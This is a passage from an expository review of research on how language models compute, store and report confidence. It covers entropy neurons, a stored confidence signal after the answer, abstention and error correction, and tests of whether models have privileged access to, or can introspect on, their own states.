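None of these systems uses its estimate to change its answer. The wagering networks and Phua's agent simply output their confidence. Kawato and Cortese (2021), in *From internal models toward metacognitive AI*, propose a design in which self-monitoring would have more influence. Their model has many modules, each pairing a network that interprets signals with one that predicts them. Mismatches within a pair, together with reward prediction errors, would determine a "responsibility signal" that controls which pairs act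 and learn. The system would then be using its own estimate, but the signal would mix reliability with relevance, as attention does. In total darkness, for example, a visual module would have a large mismatch even if it worked perfectly, because vision is no help there.

The wager and Phua's confidence output are separate from the answers they describe and can be wrong independently of them, which fits the higher-order view. Self-entropy is tied to its answer as closely as a reflexive state would need to be, but for the same reason it can't show that the probability itself is wrong.

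## How language models compute and use confidence

Phua's agent had a confidence output because its designer built one and trained it on whether the agent's answers were right. Language models learn mainly by predicting the next token of a text, but they can still give a confidence estimate for an answer. Researchers have begun to trace where in the network this estimate forms and what depends on it.

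### From the residual stream to a probability

A transformer turns the residual stream at the last position of a text into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A final normalisation subtracts the average of the vector's entries (some models skip this step) and divides by their standard deviation, so that long and short vectors end up the same length. The *unembedding matrix* then converts the vector into one score (*logit*) per token, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities.

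Token probabilities depend only on the gaps between logits. If only two tokens are in contention, with logits of 2 and 0, the first has a probability of 0.88. Halving every logit shrinks the gap to 1 and lowers that probability to 0.73, which reduces the confidence without changing the answer.

### Neurons that scale confidence down

Some neurons in the last layer of GPT-2, an early language model, have very large output weights but almost no direct effect on the logits. This is puzzling because training penalises large weights that bring no benefit. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) gave the first detailed account of how these neurons, called *entropy neurons*, work.

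In the smallest GPT-2, the running vector has 768 entries, and the unembedding matrix maps about a dozen directions in that space to nearly zero. Entropy neurons write almost entirely in those directions. Suppose the vector has a length of 10 and an entropy neuron adds 17.3 in one of these directions, at right angles to the vector. By Pythagoras's theorem, the new length is about 20. Normalisation then divides the vector by twice as much, which halves the part that affects the logits and so halves every gap between them.

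To check this, the researchers fixed each neuron at its average activity and measured how much the model's loss changed. They then repeated the measurement with the normalisation's divisor held constant. Holding the divisor constant made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons, but it removed a large part of the effect for six entropy neurons. About 80 per cent of the effect passed through normalisation in GPT-2, LLaMA2 7B and Phi-2, and about 40 per cent in Pythia and Gemma.

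Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, tested the account by retraining GPT-2 models so that each normalisation divides by a fixed number, whatever the length of the vector. In the medium-sized retrained model, fixing the three strongest entropy neurons at their averages had no effect on the loss. The retrained model was also overconfident. The average entropy of its predictions fell from 2.86 to 2.53, and its calibration error rose from about 0.02 to 0.034. Baroni and colleagues think this increase is too large to come only from disabling the entropy neurons.

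One entropy neuron in the smallest GPT-2 makes correct predictions slightly worse but prevents very large losses when the model is confidently wrong. To find what activates it, Stolfo and colleagues gave the model passages of 100 tokens, each followed by an exact copy. During the copy, the model can use what came next the first time, so it becomes more accurate and more confident. When the researchers capped the neuron's activity at its average during the original passage, the entropy of the predictions fell by up to 70 per cent. The neuron's activity depends on attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. When the researchers disabled three of these heads, the neuron's activity stayed close to its level during the original passage.

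The neuron responds to something the network is doing, so it is a more interesting candidate than a variance output for a signal about the network itself. But copying was always correct in these passages, and the neuron lowered confidence anyway. Copying can be wrong in ordinary text, and the neuron seems to lower confidence in copied tokens generally, without detecting whether a particular one is wrong.

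Entropy neurons sometimes change the answer too. In *Context Copying Modulation* (2025), Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues gave models a false statement followed by the same sentence with its ending missing, such as "Kentucky's official language is Japanese. Kentucky's official language is". The model Phi-1.5 continued with "English", but with "Japanese" when the researchers fixed 12 entropy neurons at their average values. Such changes were rare. Fixing the entropy neurons switched 0.4 per cent of the answers that came from the model's own knowledge to the false statement, compared with 0.2 per cent for randomly chosen neurons. Among answers that matched neither the model's knowledge nor the false statement, the figures were 2.5 and 0.3 per cent. Shrinking all the logits by one factor can't change which is largest, so these neurons must also have some other effect.

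### Comparison with precision

The scaling has the same arithmetic as a change in precision. Suppose a signal with Gaussian noise fits one option exactly and misses another by 2. The gap between the options' log-probabilities is half the precision times the squared miss. With a precision of 1, the gap is ½ × 1 × 4 = 2, and with a precision of 0.5 it is 1. The better option's probability is again 0.88 in the first case and 0.73 in the second.

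In a predictive coding network, precision applies to one signal among several, so lowering it makes the network rely more on the others. An entropy neuron instead scales down everything the unembedding matrix reads, so it can't favour one source of evidence over another. It also acts at the end of the network, so no later layer uses the result. If a program always picks the most probable token, changing only the scale doesn't change the text.

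Stolfo and colleagues also discovered *token-frequency neurons*, which raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of the token's frequency. If one token is 100 times as common as another and the constant of proportionality is 0.1, the neuron multiplies the odds in favour of the common token by 100^0.1, or about 1.6. When a model is uncertain, its predictions tend to resemble the overall frequencies of tokens, and these neurons move the predictions towards or away from those frequencies. They are closer to precision in this respect, because a less precise receptor in the food example moved the estimate towards the expected size.

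One such neuron in Pythia 410M makes common tokens less likely, which brings the model's predictions closer to the true frequencies. The researchers infer that the model would otherwise predict common tokens more often than they occur.

Neither type of neuron explains where the model's doubt comes from. After a language model's initial training on text, developers train it further, which changes how confident it is. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) reports that the entropy neurons are largely the same ones before and after this further training, with very similar properties, so they can't account for the change in confidence.

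### An evaluation stored after the answer

Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, looked for an earlier source by studying how Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight Google model with 62 layers, rates its own answers to trivia questions. Each prompt contained a question, the model's earlier answer, a line break, and a request to choose one of ten ratings from "No chance" to "Almost certain". The model produced its rating from the vector at the colon that ended the prompt. About 77 per cent of the answers were right. A randomly chosen right answer had a 0.71 chance of being rated higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, compared with 0.5 if the ratings were random.

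The model might work out its confidence at the colon, after the request for a rating, or it might evaluate each answer automatically and store the result. The line break directly after the answer can help to decide between these. It comes before the request, and a position in a transformer can't draw on later tokens, so the vector there can't depend on the request.

The researchers first tried *steering*. They took correctly answered questions, averaged the vectors for the 25 with the highest ratings and the 25 with the lowest, and subtracted the second average from the first. Adding a small multiple of this difference at the line break raised the model's ratings, and subtracting it lowered them. Steering worked best in layers 21 to 25 at the line break and in layers 30 to 35 at the colon, which suggests that the information moves from the line break to the colon. Steering at the token right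 after the line break had no effect.

The *patching* experiment replaced the answer's tokens with averages, which reduced ratings to the lowest class. Restoring the original vector at the line break in a single layer then recovered 24.3 per cent of the lost confidence, while restoring the next token's vector recovered none.

The patching results could mean that the line break holds either a confidence estimate for the answer or a copy of the answer, which later positions use to compute confidence. The *swap* experiment is better evidence for a stored estimate. The researchers took the vector at the line break from one question and put it into another with a different confidence. The rating moved towards that of the donor question, although the text of the question and answer was unchanged. A vector from a high-confidence question could raise a low rating. This increase is hard to explain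 without a stored confidence signal, because a copy of the donor question's answer would probably not match the new question and should lower the rating.

Finally, they blocked attention between particular positions, using a shorter prompt that asked for a digit from 0 to 9. Preventing the colon from attending to the question and answer changed the digit in about 10 per cent of cases, no more than blocking an irrelevant token did. Preventing the colon from attending to the line break changed the digit in about 21 per cent of cases. Preventing the line break from attending to the answer changed it in about 20 per cent, and this effect peaked in earlier layers. Information therefore seems to pass from the answer to the line break, and then to the colon.

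### Whether this is second-order confidence

In Fleming and Daw's first-order model, one internal state produces both the decision and the confidence in it. Kumaran and colleagues treat the probabilities of the answer's tokens as a language model's equivalent of that state, since they determine what the model writes. Six summaries of these probabilities, including the average, the lowest and the variance, together explained 10 per cent of the variation in stated confidence. The vector at the line break explained a further 38 per cent.

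The vector at the position just before the answer produces the answer's first token, but steering, patching or averaging it did not affect the rating. The researchers therefore call the stored signal second-order, because the model seems to evaluate the finished answer by a partly separate computation. As in Fleming and Daw's model, the system's own response serves as evidence, since the computation at the line break takes the answer as input.

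The comparison of 10 and 38 per cent is less decisive than it looks. The vector has 5,376 entries and also encodes the topic and wording, so it could predict ratings better than six numbers even if the ratings came partly from these. The result does show that stated confidence is not simply a report of the six summaries.

Another possibility is that language models compute confidence as in Fleming and Daw's postdecisional model, which adds later evidence to the original signal. A language model receives no new facts after its answer, but it runs every layer again at the line break and may retrieve more of what it learned in training. The weak link between stated confidence and token probabilities is evidence against this possibility, because a postdecisional system would keep the original signal.

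Given the sizes of the effects, information about confidence could also reach the colon by other routes. Restoring the line break recovered only a quarter of the confidence, and most ratings kept the same first digit when the colon couldn't attend to the line break. With the longer prompt, blocking that connection had no effect, perhaps because the information reached the colon through the many tokens in between. In Magistral Small, a model that writes out its reasoning before answering, averaging the vector at the line break made no difference, although swapping it still did. Information about confidence was spread over the reasoning, so it could probably reach the colon from elsewhere. Kumaran and colleagues regard storage and retrieval as the dominant mechanism but not the only one. Their experiments are better evidence that this mechanism exists than that it is dominant.

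The model can also distort the signal when it produces a confidence rating. In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) studied two models with about 3 billion parameters each, which often gave high ratings to wrong answers. They selected cases in which replacing the wrong answer with the right one made the model less confident, then traced which parts of the network produced the excess confidence. In both models, a few components in the middle and late layers, acting at the last token of the prompt, were the main contributors.

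Adjusting ten components in one of the models, Qwen2.5-3B, lowered its calibration error on one set of questions from 0.492 to 0.111. Better calibration needn't mean better self-knowledge, because a model that gave every answer the same confidence rating, equal to its overall accuracy, would be perfectly calibrated. But the result means that a poor confidence rating doesn't prove that the model's internal estimate is poor.

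### Declining to answer

People use confidence to decide whether to act. To test whether language models do too, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, gave four models 1,000 factual questions with four options each. The models first had to choose one of the options. The researchers measured confidence as the probability of the chosen option, after dividing the logits by a constant that made the probabilities match accuracy on other questions. They then added a fifth option, to abstain, and warned the models that some questions might have no correct answer, although every question had one.

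GPT-4o abstained on 56.6 per cent of the questions. It was right on 69.1 per cent of those it answered, compared with 63.7 per cent when it had to answer them all. Its earlier confidence predicted abstention far better than the question's difficulty or wording, or how easily a search could find relevant text, but the prediction was still modest, with a score of about 0.11 on a scale where 1 is a perfect fit. GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence was 77 per cent.

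To test for causation, the researchers steered Gemma 3 27B at the last token before its answer. The model abstained on 28.2 per cent of questions without steering, 66.5 per cent with the strongest steering towards low confidence, and 7.0 per cent with the strongest steering towards high confidence. Using a statistical analysis, they attributed 67 per cent of the effect to a shift of confidence from abstaining to the real options, and 26 per cent to a change in how the model used its confidence.

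Steering in this test could make the model less likely to abstain without changing any estimate of reliability, because the researchers built the steering direction by comparing questions where the best option was much more probable than abstaining with questions where it was only slightly more probable. The analysis has a similar problem. Its "shift of confidence" includes the fall in the probability of abstaining, which is nearly the same as the outcome that the shift is supposed to explain. A direction taken from the first phase, where abstaining wasn't an option, would have made a stronger test.

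Other results avoid this problem. Kumaran and colleagues also asked each model, separately from the abstention task, to rate its earlier answer in words. In all four models, these ratings helped predict abstention even when the analysis included the probability of the chosen option, although they were worse than the probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones. This pattern would be unexpected if abstention depended only on the strength of the model's preferred option. The researchers say it is consistent with second-order confidence but does not rule out other explanations.

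In the last phase, they told the models to abstain whenever their confidence was below a stated threshold. GPT-4o abstained more as the threshold rose, but it didn't apply the number literally. The researchers fitted a rule for the threshold at which it would abstain half the time:

threshold = 1.80 × confidence − 97.6

At a confidence of 80 per cent, this gives about 46. A model that followed the instruction exactly would switch at 80, so GPT-4o was much too cautious. Under the same wording, Gemma abstained on fewer than 5 per cent of questions until the threshold reached 80 per cent, and on only 34.4 per cent above that. The researchers then tested 20 paraphrases and used the one that made Gemma abstain most often at a threshold of 100 per cent. At that threshold, 13 of the paraphrases made it abstain on more than 80 per cent of questions. The models can combine an internal signal with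 an instruction, but how they do so depends a good deal on the prompt.

In this study the position before the answer contained much information about confidence, whereas in the trivia study it contained little and had no effect on ratings. The tasks may explain the difference. A model answering a multiple-choice question has already read every option and can evaluate them before choosing, but with an open question it has no answer to evaluate until it writes one.

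### Catching and correcting errors

A companion study, *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026), tested whether the signal at the line break also helps a model notice its mistakes. The researchers had Gemma 3 27B answer 7,227 trivia questions and rate its confidence. They then showed the model each answer and asked it whether the answer was correct and what its second answer would be. The model always chose its most probable next token, so its second answers couldn't improve through lucky sampling.

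The model accepted 98 per cent of its right answers and 68 per cent of its wrong ones. Accuracy rose from 75.5 per cent on the first attempt to 79.2 per cent on the second.

The researchers argue that a first-order system could not detect its errors, because the chosen answer is by definition the one it rates highest. This argument clearly holds when there are two options, as in the example of the viewer judging motion. With an open question, though, the best of many possible answers might have a probability of only 0.2. A first-order system could then correctly report that its answer was probably wrong, but it couldn't rate a different answer higher on the same evidence.

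The data support a separate evaluation more strongly than this argument does. Token probabilities predicted which wrong answers the model would reject no better than chance, with a score of 0.481, where 0.5 is chance. The model's stated confidence scored 0.737. A *linear probe*, a simple classifier that the researchers trained on the vector at the line break, scored 0.958, so the verdict is largely fixed before the model is asked for one. These scores measure how well each signal predicts the model's verdict, not whether the answer is right.

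When Gemma changed a wrong answer, the new one was right about a third of the time. Neither its stated confidence nor the strength of its verdict predicted which changes would succeed. A probe at the line break predicted this slightly better than chance, scoring 0.614, while the same test gave 0.774 in a smaller model, Qwen 2.5 7B. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the signal encodes whether the model has the knowledge to fix its mistake, but 0.614 is weak support for that in Gemma.

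They also compared the direction that predicts the verdict with one that predicts whether the model is likely to know the answer to a question. The two directions were almost exactly at right angles, as unrelated directions in a space of 5,376 dimensions usually are. This suggests that the probes use different information but doesn't prove it, since two probes can have different directions and still give related scores.

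The causal tests used d′, which measures how well the model distinguishes right answers from wrong ones and is zero if it is guessing. Replacing the answer's tokens with averages reduced d′ from 1.17 to 0.09. Restoring the vector at the line break in layer 30 raised it to 0.89, recovering 74 per cent of the loss. As with stated confidence, this recovery might come partly from a stored copy of the answer, and the error study has no swap experiment to rule that out.

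Averaging the vector at the line break had almost no effect on error detection when the rest of the prompt was intact. Averaging the vector at the last token of the answer in layer 27 lowered d′ to 0.82, and averaging both positions lowered it to 0.31. The signal at the line break can therefore support error detection, but it isn't necessary because the end of the answer carries much of the same information.

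### What the stored signal is about

Trivia questions usually have one right answer, so little of the error on them is data noise. A low confidence rating on a wrong answer therefore mostly reflects something the model hasn't learned. But the experiments don't compare these questions with ambiguous ones, so they can't show that the signal separates ignorance from noise. They also don't show whether the signal reflects this model's knowledge or how hard the question is for any model.

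The model also evaluates answers it didn't write. When Kumaran and colleagues inserted wrong answers of their own, the model detected these better than its own mistakes, with a d′ of 2.57 for the most plausible answers and 5.08 for unrelated ones. A supporter of the world-directed view can say that the signal estimates whether a statement is true, such as "a hare's nest is called a form", and is about the model only because the model happened to produce the statement. Fleming and Daw's comparison of second-order confidence to judging another person's performance lends some support to this reading, although they still count such confidence as self-evaluation when the performance is one's own.

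The stored signal is a state of the running network and exists without an analyst. Probes can overstate how many signals are like this. They could also read confidence from the token after the line break, where steering and patching had no effect, so information can be present at a position without the network using it there. The calibrated probabilities in the abstention study are an analyst's measure, because the researchers chose the constant that divides the logits.

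Of the mechanisms described so far that no designer built in, stated confidence comes closest to passing the test of use. The swap changes the internal estimate but not the question or answer, and the model then says the same answer is more or less likely to be right. The evidence that the same signal controls abstention is weaker, because the steering partly pushed the model directly towards abstaining. Entropy neurons affect the final probabilities, but the network doesn't use their output to judge or revise anything at that step.

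The signal at the line break is at a different position from the answer and can conflict with it, as a higher-order state would. The last token of the answer is harder to classify, because its vector carries both the answer's content and information about whether the answer is right. Kumaran and colleagues left that position out of most of their analyses because the two were hard to separate, but a reflexive state would be expected to combine them. An entropy neuron produces a similar combination in the final vector. Some directions in that vector determine the answer, and others, which the unembedding matrix maps close to zero, determine how confident the answer will be.

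## Whether a language model's confidence is about the model or the question

Almost any language model can name the capital of France, but many would struggle to name the capital of a minor medieval duchy. A model that reported high confidence on famous subjects and low confidence on obscure ones would predict its own mistakes fairly well. But its confidence would only reflect how well known each subject is, so it would predict another model's mistakes about equally well.

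Suppose two models answer the same 100 questions. Both are right on 60, both are wrong on 20, and each is the only one right on 10 of the rest. Someone who knew only the second model's results could predict the first model's correctly on 80 questions by assuming they were the same. A signal can therefore be 80 per cent accurate about a model without containing anything specific to it. Only the 20 questions on which the models differ can show which of them a signal is about.

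The usual test compares the model with an outside observer, often another language model. Both learn from the same records of the model's right and wrong answers, then predict how it will do on new questions. If the model predicts its own success better than the observer, it may have *privileged access*, meaning information about itself that the observer lacks. But it may just be a better predictor in general, so a fair test also has both models predict the observer's success.

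In an early study, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath and colleagues trained large language models to predict the probability that they would answer a question correctly. Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues write in *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (2024) that these predictions were accurate even on unfamiliar kinds of question, where larger models did better than smaller ones. Confidence also tended to rise when the prompt contained a relevant hint. But a hint makes a question easier for any model, so confidence would also rise if it reflected only how easy the question was.

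### Comparing a model with an outside observer

*Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) reports an experiment that trained two large models, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B, to predict their own and each other's correctness on MMLU, a standard collection of multiple-choice exam questions. Neither model had an advantage in predicting itself. Given the answers, Qwen predicted both models' correctness better than Llama did. Given only the questions, the two were about equally good at predicting Qwen's correctness, and about equally good at predicting Llama's.

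Whether a model appears to have privileged access to its own chance of being right depends on the outside predictor it is compared with. In *No Answer Needed* (2025), linear probes used a model's residual stream at the end of a question to predict whether its answer would be right. A probe trained on trivia also worked on other factual subjects. There it did better than a predictor based on question embeddings, numerical summaries of a text's meaning computed without the model under test. This suggests privileged access but doesn't establish it, because another language model's internal states might reveal more about a question's difficulty than an embedding does.

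In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to predict whether three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters would answer questions correctly. Some probes read the model's own states after the question, and others read the states of another language model or an embedding model. The score is the chance that a probe ranks a question the model gets right above one it gets wrong, so guessing scores 0.5.

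On the full test sets, probes on a model's own states had no reliable advantage over probes on other models' states. Gemma-2-9B's states did seem to predict its own behavior slightly better on factual questions. But they were usually also the best outside source for predicting the other models, so they probably represent the questions better in general.

The models were right or wrong together on about 80 per cent of the factual questions and 75 per cent of the mathematical ones. Ashuach and colleagues therefore tested the same probes on only the questions where the model and the observer had different results, and added a model with 32 billion parameters. On two of the three factual datasets, the probe on a model's own states did better for all four models, by 0.015 to 0.034. The gains on the third were weaker and less consistent, and they found no reliable advantage on either mathematical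 dataset.

On factual questions, the advantage was close to zero in the early layers and grew in the later ones. Ashuach and colleagues suggest that states in the later layers reflect whether a model has retrieved the fact from memory, which differs between models. The difficulty of a mathematical problem may depend more on its structure, which is available to any model.

The advantage is small, and its size is hard to interpret. For one of the factual datasets, TriviaQA, the published differences imply that probes on a model's own states scored only about 0.49 to 0.57 on the disputed questions, which is close to guessing. Selecting disputed questions also puts the observer at a disadvantage. In the example with 100 questions, an observer whose states perfectly indicated its own success would make the wrong prediction about the first model on all 20 disputed questions. Some of the gap may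 come from the observer's states indicating its own success rather than the first model's. But this could happen only if the observer's states contained information specific to the observer, so it would still be evidence that such information exists.

### Comparing the confidence of twenty models

Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, asked 20 models from seven developers to say, yes or no, whether they could answer questions from six benchmarks. The newest models tested were GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the results may not hold for the models that have since replaced them.

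If confidence is specific to a model, then when one model predicts that it will answer a question correctly and another predicts that it won't, the first should be more likely to succeed. Moran and Whiting measured this with a correlation, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one. It averaged 0.037 on general knowledge and 0.025 on olympiad mathematics. A strong model that usually predicts success and a weak one that usually predicts failure would produce some correlation even if neither model's predictions depended on which questions it would get right. When they compared only models with similar overall accuracy, the relation disappeared on all but one benchmark.

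The exception was a set of competition mathematics problems, with an average of 0.072. The relation came mostly from pairs in which only one model had been trained in step-by-step reasoning. When asked whether they could solve a problem, models with this training often solved it first and then reported how the attempt had gone. Moran and Whiting were looking for self-knowledge that doesn't depend on trying the task, so they don't count this. But trying a problem is a reasonable way to find out whether one can solve it, and the result is specific to the model that tried.

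They also asked one or two typical models per benchmark the same question 20 times, and used the share of yes answers as a graded measure of confidence. They compared this with the average of all the models' single answers. The scores below give the chance that a question the model got right has a higher confidence than one it got wrong.

| Questions | Model | Its own confidence | All models' confidence |
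|---|---|---|---|
| Law | Gemini Flash | 0.474 | 0.532 |
| Competition mathematics | GPT-4o | 0.630 | 0.742 |
| Academic subjects | GPT-4o | 0.632 | 0.630 |
| Scientific code | Llama 3.1-70B | 0.590 | 0.657 |
| Olympiad mathematics | Mistral Medium 3.1 | 0.664 | 0.728 |
| General knowledge | Claude 3 Haiku | 0.622 | 0.750 |
| General knowledge | GPT-4o | 0.731 | 0.751 |

The pooled confidence predicted a model's success better than the model's own confidence in six of the seven cases, and the seventh was nearly a tie. But averaging many judgements cancels out individual errors about difficulty, so the pooled confidence could predict better even if a model's own confidence contained some information about that model. The comparison of pairs is therefore better evidence.

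A yes-or-no answer may also leave out information the model has. Moran and Whiting trained a simple classifier on the question and the text a model wrote while judging its confidence, using features such as how often it wrote "maybe" or "wait". On academic subjects, the classifier scored 0.706 and the model's own confidence scored 0.632. On law, the scores were 0.788 and 0.474, although features of the question alone gave 0.662.

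### What models learn when trained to predict their accuracy

Models may be bad at reporting what they could detect if they haven't been trained to do so. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, trained ten open-weight models, mostly with 3 to 9 billion parameters, to predict their own accuracy before answering. The multiple-choice questions covered academic subjects, medicine and arithmetic. Training and test questions came from different topics, so a model trained on surgery and pharmacology, for example, was tested on ophthalmology.

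They defined a model's accuracy on a question as the probability it gave to the correct option. They also measured its *output consistency*, which is how concentrated its probabilities are on one option, right or wrong:

output consistency = 1 − H / ln(number of options)

H is the entropy of the probabilities, using natural logarithms. Output consistency is 0 if every option has the same probability and 1 if one option has all of it. If a model gives one of four options a probability of 0.97 and the others 0.01 each, its output consistency is about 0.88. Its accuracy is 0.97 if the most probable option is correct and 0.01 if another one is.

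The researchers first asked the models to state their chance of being right as a percentage. These estimates had almost no relation to accuracy on the test questions, with an average correlation of 0.04. The researchers then added a small set of trainable weights to each model and a linear probe to its final layer, and trained both to predict the original model's accuracy. The correlation rose to 0.73. Part of the increase may come from using a probe instead of a verbal report, rather than from the training.

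The average combines subjects with different results. In one model, Qwen3.5-9B, trained confidence on the medical test correlated more strongly with output consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). On arithmetic it correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with output consistency (0.84). On the medical test, the model often chose the same wrong option with a high probability, and its trained confidence was then high too. That confidence never fell below 25 per cent, the accuracy of random guessing among four options, although the true accuracy was close to zero on many questions.

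The other models mostly followed the same pattern. On academic and medical questions, the correlation with accuracy was on average 0.12 lower than the correlation with output consistency. On arithmetic it was 0.27 higher.

Yax and colleagues attribute this to the distance between the training and test questions. The arithmetic test, multiplication by one-digit numbers, was very similar to the training questions, which covered addition and subtraction with one-digit numbers and multiplication by larger ones. On the academic and medical tests, the confidence of the models trained on arithmetic followed output consistency instead of accuracy. Across about 38,600 test questions, the further a question was from the training data, the more closely confidence matched output consistency rather than accuracy (correlation 0.49).

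The two abilities also developed at different times. Early in training, confidence on academic and medical questions followed output consistency. With more training, it matched accuracy almost perfectly on the training questions, but not on the new topics.

Output consistency is a property of the final probabilities, so a probe on the last layer might only be detecting the calculation of those probabilities. To check this, Yax and colleagues retrained the models with the probe halfway through the network. The average correlation between confidence and accuracy fell from 0.73 to 0.55, but confidence on academic and medical questions still followed output consistency about as closely as before. On arithmetic, confidence had correlated more strongly with accuracy than with output consistency, and the difference fell from 0.27 to 0.02. The middle layers therefore contain information about how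 concentrated the final probabilities will be, but tracking accuracy seems to need the later layers.

Yax and colleagues compare tracking output consistency to *first-person metacognition*, in which the model reads a property of its own internal state. They compare tracking accuracy to *third-person metacognition*, in which the model learns from its past results which topics it is good at, as an outside observer could. They argue that tracking output consistency generalises better because a model has no direct access to the truth. It can hold a false belief as firmly as a true one, and its internal state may not differ between the two.

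This distinction is plausible, but the experiment doesn't include an outside observer. Another model might predict from the question alone how concentrated the first model's answers will be, since models probably spread their probabilities more on hard questions. If it can, even the "first-person" signal could be mostly about the question.

Output consistency is also a rescaled form of the self-entropy that a classifier's probabilities already imply, so a monitor that predicts it gives little information beyond what is in the output. And the study covers only small models that chose among listed options without writing their reasoning. Larger models, or models that write open-ended answers, may learn something else.

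### Questions with one answer and questions with many

None of this shows whether a model distinguishes its own ignorance from noise in the data, and neither did the earlier trivia experiments. Ordinary text can be used to test this, because some unfinished sentences have one right continuation and others have many. After "Vänern is the largest lake in", the next word is almost certain to be "Sweden", so a model that is unsure has something to learn. After "Vänern is", many words would be reasonable, so even a well-trained model should be unsure.

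Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues used a larger model to classify a small model's uncertainty as ignorance or noise. They collected tokens about which the small model was uncertain, with entropy between 2 and 3 bits. They counted the uncertainty as ignorance if the large model was nearly certain, and as noise if the large model's entropy was also between 2 and 3 bits. They then trained a linear probe to distinguish the two groups using only the small model's internal states.

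With LLaMA models of 7 and 65 billion parameters, the probe scored 0.93 on recent Wikipedia articles. The small model's entropy alone scored 0.54, so the probe used information beyond the overall level of uncertainty. Without further training, the same probe scored 0.79 on computer code and 0.88 on question-and-answer forums. The groups left out intermediate cases, and including them lowered the share of correct classifications from 85 to about 75 per cent.

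They also tried a method that needs no large model in use. They put a possible next token in the prompt as a hint and repeated the original text. A model that lacks a fact should tend to copy the hint, but when several words would fit, it should still give probability to the others. The method scored 0.68 with the same pair of LLaMA models but did no better than the baseline with the Pythia models.

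The large model is an imperfect standard because it also lacks some knowledge, and the resulting uncertainty counts as noise. The probes still show that a language model's states can contain separate information about two kinds of uncertainty that its output entropy mixes. But the groups differ in whether the text has one likely continuation, which is a fact about the text. Ahdritz and colleagues conclude that models "know what is knowable". To identify its own ignorance, a model would have to combine this information about the text with the fact that it is uncertain.

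### Whether language models can report their internal states

Several studies in 2026 tested more broadly whether language models can access their own internal states, not just whether they can predict if their answers are correct. Their conclusions differ, partly because researchers define this access differently. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026), a survey, finds no consensus on how to define or measure such abilities.

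In some of these studies, models predict their own behaviour. Binder and colleagues reported in 2024 that models trained to do this predicted themselves better than other models trained on the same data could predict them. In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) tested models without such training. The tasks included predicting a particular word in an upcoming response and a choice in an ethical dilemma. Models generally predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (p = 0.021).

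However, the other models had no records of the behaviour they were predicting, so they weren't equally informed. A model asked for the third word of its response can produce the start of that response internally and give the third word. Another model doing the same would give a different word, even if neither had any representation of itself.

Naphade and colleagues also gave GPT-5.2 ethical dilemmas and asked it to predict, without reasoning, what it would choose after reasoning. Its predictions were closer to its later choices than its immediate answers were. They interpret this as the model having access to its longer-term behaviour. But in a smaller model, Qwen3-32B, they found that asking for a prediction spread the model's attention more widely over the prompt. They suggest that this leads to a more careful analysis of the dilemma, which could bring the prediction closer to the later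 choice without the model examining itself.

*Would this change your answer?* (2026) compared a model's predictions of its own behaviour with those of an equally informed outside model. Researchers trained both Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on claims about how their own and each other's behaviour would change in different circumstances. The outside model predicted behaviour as well as the model itself did, so there was no sign of privileged access.

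*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) supports the opposite conclusion with a different method. Models explained their answers, and researchers measured how much the explanations helped predict the models' behaviour. They then replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. The original explanations helped more, even when the replacement came from a stronger model. Part of this advantage could come from some models having access to their own written reasoning, but it also appeared in Gemma 3 models, which don't produce any. This shows that explanations contain information specific to the model, although it could come from what the model tends to believe about the topic rather than from monitoring its own states.

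#### Reports of hidden states

Other studies measure something inside a model and ask the model to report it. In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) gave models questions that suggested a false answer, such as New York for the capital of France. They measured how strongly the true and false answers were present in each model's internal states while it reasoned, and sorted each measurement into one of three levels. After seeing examples labeled with the correct levels, the models often predicted the levels for new cases well above chance.

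Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, tested whether this requires any access to those states. They trained linear probes on the initial embeddings of two names, such as "France" and "Rome", before any layer had processed them. For Llama 3-70B, the probes predicted the true answer's level in 50 per cent of cases and the false answer's in 55 per cent, compared with 46 and 54 per cent for the model's own reports. For Gemma 3-27B, they reached 57 and 50 per cent, compared with 48 and 42. The names alone contained enough information to match the accuracy of the reports, perhaps because they indicate how common each subject is in text.

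A second control used an earlier task from Ji-An and colleagues, in which models learned to report labels based on a direction in their own hidden states. The original direction separated descriptions of ethical and unethical actions, so a model could succeed by judging the actions. When Singh and colleagues removed this clue by shuffling the ethical labels before finding the direction, the models' accuracy fell almost to that of always giving the most common label. These controls show that the original successes don't require access to hidden states. The models might still have such access but be unable to learn an arbitrary direction from a few examples.

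#### Detecting a change from outside

Researchers can also add a vector for a concept to a model's internal states and ask the model whether it notices a change. The input is the same either way, so a correct report must depend on an internal state. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude models could sometimes detect such changes. Singh and colleagues repeated the test with open-weight models and added a condition in which they used the prompt to push the model towards a concept without adding a vector, for instance by telling the model it was obsessed with that concept.

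Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B often detected vectors added to their hidden states and rarely reported one when nothing had changed. But they also reported an added vector when only the prompt had changed, and they still couldn't tell the two cases apart when the researchers included a changed prompt as a third possible answer. Singh and colleagues conclude that the models may be detecting that something is unusual, not that someone has altered their states. They also argue that dependence on hidden states isn't enough for introspection. For example, a model uses its hidden states to judge whether a film review is positive without representing those states.

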